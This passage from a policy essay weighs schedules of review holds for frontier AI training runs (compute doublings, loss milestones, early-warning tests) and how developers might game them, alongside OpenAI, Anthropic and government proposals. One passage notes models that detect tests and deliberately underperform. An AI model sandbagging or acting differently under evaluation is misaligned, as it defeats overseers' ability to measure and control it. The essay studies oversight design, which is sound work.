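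According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Kaplan's warning about manipulation rests on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. Developers now track loss because an accurate figure helps them plan. If a high figure let them keep training, they would have a reason to inflate it.

A developer could also comply with the limit but defeat its purpose. With a limit of 0.70, the developer in the example could stop pretraining at 0.705, after about 6.7 × 10²⁶ operations, and put the other 9.3 × 10²⁶ into RL. That is more than twice the RL compute assumed earlier, and no loss milestone would interrupt it. Kaplan's worry about flawed rewards would then apply to a larger share of the training.

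Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* argues that RL uses compute very inefficiently, which would limit how far a developer could replace pretraining with it. But OpenAI relied on RL for 18 months even though it had no limit to avoid, which suggests that the inefficiency would not deter every developer. A loss schedule would therefore need the same separate count of RL operations as a compute schedule.

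According to Faisal, Kaplan would replace a single loss limit with a capability score taken after RL, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Goodhart's law applies to these too. A developer could lower its index score by training less on the skills the index covers, or by putting less effort into testing. As a safeguard, Kaplan would place outside auditors in the companies, where they could check the figures for models the public can't use.

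### Evaluation results

Developers have the most discretion over evaluations. They usually choose the evaluators, how much time and which tools the evaluators get, and which checkpoint is tested. Evaluations vary greatly in the resources they take, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, so an outsider who sees only a low score can't tell whether the model is weak or the test was.

Outside evaluators help only if they get enough access. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 forum post, infers from Anthropic's documentation that the UK's AISI had only shallow access to that model, while Google DeepMind let external testers turn its safety filters down or off. If a model refuses to answer questions about hacking, testers measure its refusals instead of its skill. The rules could require at least a version of the model that rarely refuses, a fixed number of weeks, the right to fine-tune, and access to the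 developer's own best methods. Developers already give some evaluators parts of this, so the remaining obstacle is mostly reaching agreement.

The choice of models can change the result as much as the quality of the test. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses METR's review of Anthropic. He writes that, with only the public models, one could argue that the pace of progress had not changed apart from a jump at Mythos. Including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. METR had unusually deep access, but Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed the conclusions about risk, so readers can't check them.

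A developer could also schedule its test shortly before adding the data most likely to improve a dangerous skill. The reviewer could prevent this by picking the checkpoint at random from the hashed copies, without warning.

A developer can choose a favourable reading of even an honest score. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. If the alert threshold were 16 hours, a developer that used the central estimate would continue training, and one that used the top of the range would stop. A developer could also report results selectively. Suppose a test score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A developer that ran the test five times and reported the lowest score would understate the model's ability by about 6 points on average,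 so a model at 45% would appear just below a 40% threshold. Fixing the statistic in advance and logging every test would remedy this, and neither requires new technology.

Some models behave differently when they detect a test, or deliberately underperform. A low score can therefore understate a model's capabilities even when the developer has done nothing to lower it, and signs of either behaviour should prompt the reviewer to look further.

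Verified evaluations could let an outsider trust a result without trusting the developer. The developer and evaluator would agree on the test code and run it with confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that protects data while the chip processes it. The developer would not see the test questions, the evaluator would not see the weights, and a hash could show that the tested model was the checkpoint from the run. UN Scientific Advisory Board members think that the technology can already support some checks but that some states could probably break its protections. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that existing chips are secure enough against well-resourced states, and warn that the science of evaluation is still immature. Even a verified score would not show whether the evaluators had tried hard enough to elicit the model's capabilities.

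A person inside the company may be more useful than a secure chip for questions of effort. Amodei and Kaplan have both proposed embedded evaluators, and thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI will allow at least some form of them. The arrangement is new, and its value will depend on whether the evaluators can see the company's test logs, choose checkpoints and publish their findings without the company's consent.

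An evaluator with that access could also compare the measures with each other. If the developer in the example overstated its loss by 0.02, it would report 0.72 on day 47, although its forecast from small runs had put 0.72 on day 29. It would have to explain the 18-day delay or falsify the forecast as well. The gap would not prove manipulation, since runs sometimes progress more slowly than forecast, but it would give the evaluator a reason to ask for the checkpoint and measure the loss independently.

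## Which schedule suits an international licence

A schedule that works well inside one company may not be good enough for an international licence. A national regulator can question a developer's staff and demand its records, but governments that recognise each other's licences have to accept reviews done in other countries, based on evidence they may never see, and some will expect their rivals to cheat.

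### What states need from a schedule

An international licence needs hold points that mean the same thing in every country. If a rule stopped an American run but let an equally capable Chinese run continue, the United States would have little reason to stay in the agreement. The rule also has to cover models that don't work with ordinary text, such as those trained on protein sequences.

Reviewers need to know roughly when holds will come so they can have staff ready. Developers need to show how far a run has progressed without revealing their methods to competitors or foreign governments. The measurement should be hard to dispute, because states take far longer to settle disputes than any company will leave its chips idle. Someone also has to be able to change the numbers that determine when holds occur as training methods improve.

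The table rates each schedule on these needs.

| Need | Compute intervals | Loss milestones | Early-warning tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning everywhere | Good for raw operations, poor for effective compute | Poor until developers share a test text | Fair, if every country uses the same tasks and effort |
| Predictable dates | Good | Fair, from forecasts | Poor |
| Protects trade secrets | Good for raw operations, poor for effective compute | Fair | Poor, because reviewers need the model itself |
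| Few disputes | Good for raw operations, poor for effective compute | Fair | Poor |
| Easy to update | Poor for raw operations, fair for effective compute | Fair | Poor, because someone has to keep writing harder tests |

Raw compute is the easiest measure to apply internationally because an operation is the same in every country. Inspectors can also count operations for a protein model as easily as for a chatbot. The licence would still have to specify the number format and whether compute used for reinforcement learning and synthetic data counts, since Californian and European law already differ on this.

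Limits based on loss cause more trouble. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's tokeniser divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. With an illustrative difference of 30%, a limit of 0.70 would stop an Anthropic model with a loss of 0.62 but not an OpenAI model with a loss of 0.80, even though both predicted the text equally well. Measuring loss in bits per byte would correct this, but the members would also have to agree on a language for the test. An English text would favour a developer that trained mostly on Chinese, because its model would predict the text worse than its general ability would suggest.

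Early-warning tests are risky to share between governments. If every member government holds the hacking tasks, some tasks will reach developers, who could train models on them or avoid training the skills they test. Shared biology tasks might teach a dangerous procedure. Governments could each write their own tests, but then a 40% threshold would represent different levels of capability in different countries.

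A compute schedule makes the dates of hold points easy to predict. An agency could calculate from the declared number of chips, before the example run began, that it would stop after 12.5, 25, 50 and 100 days of training. Developers will also want deadlines for the reviews. According to *Certified Safe*, a 1938 law gave the US Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to reject a new drug, and amendments in 1962 raised this to 180. Deadlines that long would not suit hold points inside a run. Three 60-day reviews during the example run would add 180 days to its 100 days of training. A licence would need deadlines of a week or two, and it would have to specify whether a run may continue when the reviewer misses one.

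METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much of the evidence a reviewer sees can be withheld from everyone else. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but METR kept the right to say so and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but says that revealing what drives the company's progress would show others how to go faster.

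Under an international licence, foreign governments, like METR's readers, would get a conclusion and a list of what the reviewer left out. The licence could copy METR's terms and require reviewers to say which conclusions depend on withheld evidence. Foreign governments still couldn't check those conclusions, but they would know how much they were taking on trust.

Treaties often put technical numbers in an annex that a committee can change without a new round of ratification, and hold points would belong there. The committee would still have to agree on whether to raise or lower the numbers. In 2024, Belfield expected regulators to raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations over time, so that it covered only a few frontier systems. Better methods have since created pressure to lower it. Members would also disagree out of self-interest. A rule that counts raw operations is lighter on developers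 that train efficiently, and countries short of advanced chips have a strong reason to encourage such developers.

### Proposals for approving training runs

*Certified Safe* bases its proposal on the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft types. A developer planning a run above a large compute threshold first applies for a Training Authorization, which sets out the timeline, estimates how the model's abilities will grow, and confirms that agreed security measures are in place. During training, the developer evaluates checkpoints, and a board can halt a run that is ahead of its projections.

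This trigger depends on the gap between forecast and result, not on a fixed score. Suppose a developer projects that its model will solve 20% of a set of hacking tasks at 4 × 10²⁶ operations and 30% at 8 × 10²⁶, and the model solves 35% at the earlier point. A 40% alert threshold would not yet have stopped the run, but the board could stop it because the model is improving much faster than the developer expected.

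A developer could avoid a capability-triggered hold by projecting scores so high that its model never exceeded them. But the regulator would then know before training starts that the model may become dangerous, and could demand stronger safeguards as a condition of authorisation. The developer therefore has a reason not to project too high or too low. This is useful for a licence between states, where nobody can easily verify the developer's private expectations.

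*Certified Safe* acknowledges that compute thresholds may be inadequate and lists this among the main difficulties with its scheme. It urges governments and companies to improve evaluation techniques and compute tracking before anyone relies on such a system.

Belfield proposes introducing approval in stages. Companies would first notify their government of planned frontier runs. Later they would also submit a risk assessment, perhaps as a safety case, and get comments from independent assessors. Eventually the runs would need advance approval, as rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments already do. Independent evaluators would test the model throughout training, and authorities would halt runs that broke the rules.

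At the international level, Belfield's agency would align and monitor these national systems. It would start with joint evaluations and a network of national safety institutes, and only later try out inspections of data centres. A separate agreement would encourage countries to join by barring those without a certified system from importing the most advanced chips. Foreign governments would have to trust the agency to notice if a national regulator stopped doing its job, but they would not have to approve each run.

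Belfield ties the system to compute because governments often learn what a model can do only after training. He also says his scenarios would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations weakens the case for his threshold for single runs. It weakens the case for the chip agreement less, since developers still need enormous numbers of chips.

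The closest text already in use is the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that companies can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it must define trigger points at which they will run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests. The code suggests defining these points by time, training compute, stage of development or how widely people can use the model, among other things. A company could therefore adopt a doubling schedule, a monthly one or a mix of the two.

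The trigger points set when tests happen, and training can continue during them. Companies that sign the code also promise to continue developing a model only if its risks are acceptable, but they judge that themselves. To turn a trigger point into a hold point, the EU would have to name a reviewer and forbid training past that point until the reviewer agreed. The EU would also have to make the code's flexible definitions uniform, or two companies under the same licence could stop at very different stages.

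### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

OpenAI wants loss to be one of several shared benchmarks, and would base the first limit on how reliably developers can monitor a model. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* on thezvi, quotes Altman, who hopes the companies will agree on common limits. Altman presents the discussion of perplexity as a way to carry out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which leading companies promised to set safety standards. OpenAI also wants an international body that could slow AI development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

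A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but thinks it is much better than compute alone, because so much of the recent acceleration comes from efficiency. OpenAI's proposal is not yet a licence because it has no procedure for stopping a run partway through and no outside reviewer with a veto.

Anthropic prefers to use several measures. Kaplan defines the goal as preventing AI systems from developing their own successors (recursive self-improvement) without human oversight. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well staff oversee AI agents, and how they divide their compute. Evaluators from several outside organisations would monitor these figures.

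These figures describe a company rather than a model, so a regulator cannot use them to decide when to stop a particular run. They could help to set the interval between holds. If AI systems were doing much more of a company's research than before, a regulator could shorten the interval from 2× to 1.5×, since methods would probably improve faster during the run.

Amodei's essay of 30 November goes furthest towards law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report, sets out his five principles for companies at or near the frontier:

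- Companies assess the risks before releasing a model, and also when they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally. They disclose serious incidents.
- Government bodies or approved third parties test and audit models. Authorities can stop release, internal use or training, under clear procedures, if the risk to society is unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators get access similar to an employee's.
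- After a large gain in capability, a company waits about 60 to 90 days before it uses the new model to improve the next generation. The responsible agency can extend this.
- Models at a given level of capability have to meet matching safety and security standards. Authorities can block training or deployment if they don't.

The last of Amodei's principles would give legal force to something like a capability trigger. Unlike a hold point, though, it would let training continue until an authority decided to stop it, so the authority would have to notice the problem and win any argument with the company while the model kept improving. Scheduled holds would give the authority time to check for problems before training resumed.

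Mowshowitz doubts that the principles would bind a reluctant company. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi), he supports independent audits of risk reports but doesn't see how a law could specify a report that companies couldn't easily game. He points out that Anthropic itself wrote a separate compliance document for California's SB 53 alongside its own safety policy. He also thinks the promise of employee-like access hasn't been fully kept in practice, because companies have intellectual property to protect. But six METR researchers have had employee-like privileges for new Claude models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

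Other critics think the whole approach would have too little effect. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects to the 14-day waiting period that Anthropic adopted voluntarily. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that Claude would take six more generations to become extremely dangerous once AI systems start improving themselves. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, while the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would add 12 to 18 months, a more serious delay. Häggström compares Amodei's plan to driving a little more slowly through fog near a cliff, when the driver ought to stop.

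His comparison applies to hold points too, since a review helps only if the reviewer can recognise the danger. Amodei answers that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. An international licence makes that question practical, because it would bind some of the competitors whose progress Amodei gives as a reason not to pause.

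### Where governments stand

None of the United States, the EU or China requires a reviewer's consent partway through training. President Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, according to ETV Bharat. The Associated Press reported in September that the White House accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, so a company that trained past an agreed limit would be breaking its commitment but not the law.

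Congress may go further. According to Punto Informatico, a law on AI development is more likely in the new Congress, which will have a Democratic majority, though Trump could veto it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban "superintelligent" AI permanently. A ban would need many of the same measurements as a licence, since someone would have to decide when a model in training is about to reach the banned level, but no safeguard would allow the developer to continue.

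The EU has the most developed rules, and the AI Act applies to any company that sells a model in Europe, wherever it trained the model. The Act requires companies to notify the Commission, but this gives the Commission no control over a run under way in Texas or Hangzhou.

China's position on hold points is the least clear. Belfield noted in 2024 that a draft Chinese AI law used compute to decide which models needed extra scrutiny, and that China had committed to setting up an AI safety institute. Axios reported that, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue between the two countries. Amodei welcomes the incident channel in his essay. Through it, each government would learn of an accident in the other's laboratories after it happened, but foreign inspectors would not be able to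 examine a training run.

Chips are the hardest issue between the two. Belfield's agency works because members get chips that outsiders don't. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety but keep its export controls, which would remove the reward Belfield offers. China would then accept inspections mainly to have American companies inspected in the same way. That may be enough if the Chinese government fears an American accident or lead, but it is a weaker bargain than Belfield's.

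Compute is the measure these governments have most in common. The AI Act, the Chinese draft and the state laws in California and New York all use it, as did President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. In a first agreement, governments would therefore find compute intervals easier to adopt than loss or test results, which none of these texts uses in the same way.

### A combined licence for the example run

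A licence could set the main holds at fixed compute intervals and add others when test results trigger them. The example run uses 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations, sixteen times as many as the last approved model, and for simplicity the developer's methods are assumed to be no more efficient than before. Under the licence, pretraining stops at every doubling of effective compute since the last release. An automated test that takes little compute runs every tenth of a doubling, and a positive result also stops training. During RL, training stops at least every ten days.

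The regulator in the data centre's country releases each hold, as in nuclear licensing. An international agency receives notice of every hold and release, and audits whether the regulator follows the rules. An independent evaluator works inside the company.

Before training starts, the developer declares its chips and start date and submits its data plan and its forecasts of loss and test scores. The regulator checks the security of the weights and the isolation of the test environment. The first two holds come at 2 and 4 × 10²⁶ operations, on days 12.5 and 25 of training, and the regulator releases both.

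Around day 38, the 26th of the 40 planned tests gives a positive result for hacking, at 6 × 10²⁶ operations. The next scheduled hold is at 8 × 10²⁶, twelve days away. The developer stops the run the same day, saves a checkpoint and sends its hash to the regulator, which tells the agency that a hold has begun. The notice contains no test questions or scores.

The independent evaluator then spends two or three days running better tests, using a different method from the automated one. If the evaluator finds nothing, the regulator lets training resume and the next hold stays at 8 × 10²⁶. The agency can later check how often this happens at each company. If the tests confirm the automated result, a full review begins.

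The reviewers fine-tune the checkpoint to find out how far its hacking skills go. They also test older checkpoints. The automated test two and a half days earlier was negative, so the ability may be very recent. But if the checkpoint that the regulator released at 4 × 10²⁶ also has it, the last review missed it, and the reviewers have to ask what else that review missed. They compare the company's security with what the model can now do, and estimate what it will be able to do by the next hold.

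The regulator can refuse to release the hold, release it immediately, or release it after the developer has completed specific repairs. Meanwhile, the developer keeps the checkpoint under the stricter security that the result requires.

A release raises the question of where the next holds go. The licence could settle this in three ways.

| Rule after the release | Later pretraining holds (10²⁶ operations) | Day of training | Longest stretch without a hold |
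|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original positions | 8, 16 | 50, 100 | 50 days |
| Count doublings from the released checkpoint | 12, 16 | 75, 100 | 37.5 days |
| Count in steps of 1.5× from the released checkpoint | 9, 13.5, 16 | 56, 84, 100 | 28 days |

Counting doublings from the released checkpoint follows the logic of the schedule, because reviewers have just examined the model at 6 × 10²⁶ and would learn little new at 8 × 10²⁶. But it lets a model with a known dangerous skill train as far before its next review as a model without one. Steps of 1.5× add one hold and limit how far the skill can grow between reviews. The licence could use 2× as the default and let the regulator choose the shorter step after a confirmed positive result.

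The regulator also has to raise the alert threshold or set harder tasks with each release. Otherwise, a model that passed the threshold at 6 × 10²⁶ will very probably pass it again at the next test, three days later, and the remaining 14 tests would all stop the run for a reason the reviewers already know. If nobody has a harder set of tasks ready, the automated test can no longer warn of further growth in that skill, and the regulator should shorten the step between fixed holds until there is one.

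Pretraining ends with the hold at 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations. The ten-day limit then puts holds on days 10 and 20 of the 25 days of RL, plus one at the end. A separate doubling rule for RL would start with holds after 1.25, 2.5 and 5 days, which are too close together for week-long reviews. The drawback of the time limit is the long gap before the first RL hold. By day 10 the model has had sixteen times as much RL as its predecessor, and until then the licence depends on the lightweight test, which the developer should run daily.

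If the regulator counts doublings from the released checkpoint, the whole run has eight holds, seven of which interrupt training. If six of those seven reviews take a week each and the one after the positive test takes three weeks, the holds add 63 days to 125 days of training, making the run about 50% longer. Without a positive test, six interruptions would add 42 days. Amodei's waiting period, if states adopted it, would begin after the final release and delay the next generation instead of this one.

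### The case against combining

A developer would object first to the delay. Most of it comes from the doubling holds and the RL time limit, which stop every large run, including those of harmless models. The licence could keep the frequent test and place fixed holds at every fourfold increase instead of every doubling, which would remove two of the four scheduled pretraining holds. However, if the test missed half of all dangerous abilities, the average overshoot would rise from about 0.28 doublings to 0.53. The extra holds protect against tests that all miss the same abilities, and states could reasonably decide that fewer holds give enough protection.

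The agency and the national regulators would also need more staff. Belfield expected international governance to focus on five to ten companies, each with one or two frontier runs a year, or 5 to 20 runs in total. Four pretraining holds per run would require 20 to 80 reviews a year, while the combined licence's seven scheduled holds would require 35 to 140. If each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and each run has 40 tests in pretraining and 25 in RL, false alarms would add 3 to 13 reviews a year. At two weeks per review, 140 reviews would keep about six teams busy all year, compared with three or four for the pretraining holds alone.

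Six teams would have few people compared with the staff of one AI company, but they would be hard to recruit because most people who can get the best performance from a frontier model already work for the developers. An agency that had seen the weaknesses of every leading laboratory would also be an attractive target for spies.

Disputes are a more serious objection to capability triggers. A developer can hardly deny that its chips have performed 4 × 10²⁶ operations, but it can argue for weeks about whether a positive test was valid, as METR's three different scores for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest. If training continues during the argument, the hold has no effect. If training stays on hold, a rival government has a reason to prolong the argument, so adding capability triggers to a treaty gives every member a new way to obstruct the others.

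The treaty could cover only the compute holds and leave the tests to national regulators. Foreign governments could then verify that a run stopped at 4 × 10²⁶ operations but could not contest a positive result at 6 × 10²⁶. This would keep arguments about evaluations inside one country, though it would also let governments set lenient thresholds for their own companies. The agency could publish a minimum standard for the tests and check the logs, but it would struggle to prove that a regulator had accepted a half-hearted evaluation.

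Opponents of a combined licence can also object that it would take a long time to negotiate. States could agree on notification and compute holds using figures already in their laws, but they could not agree on shared tests until there were tests that stay useful for more than a year. Belfield's staged path allows for this, since regulators could add tests to a working system later. But even the first version would need a separate count or a time limit for RL.
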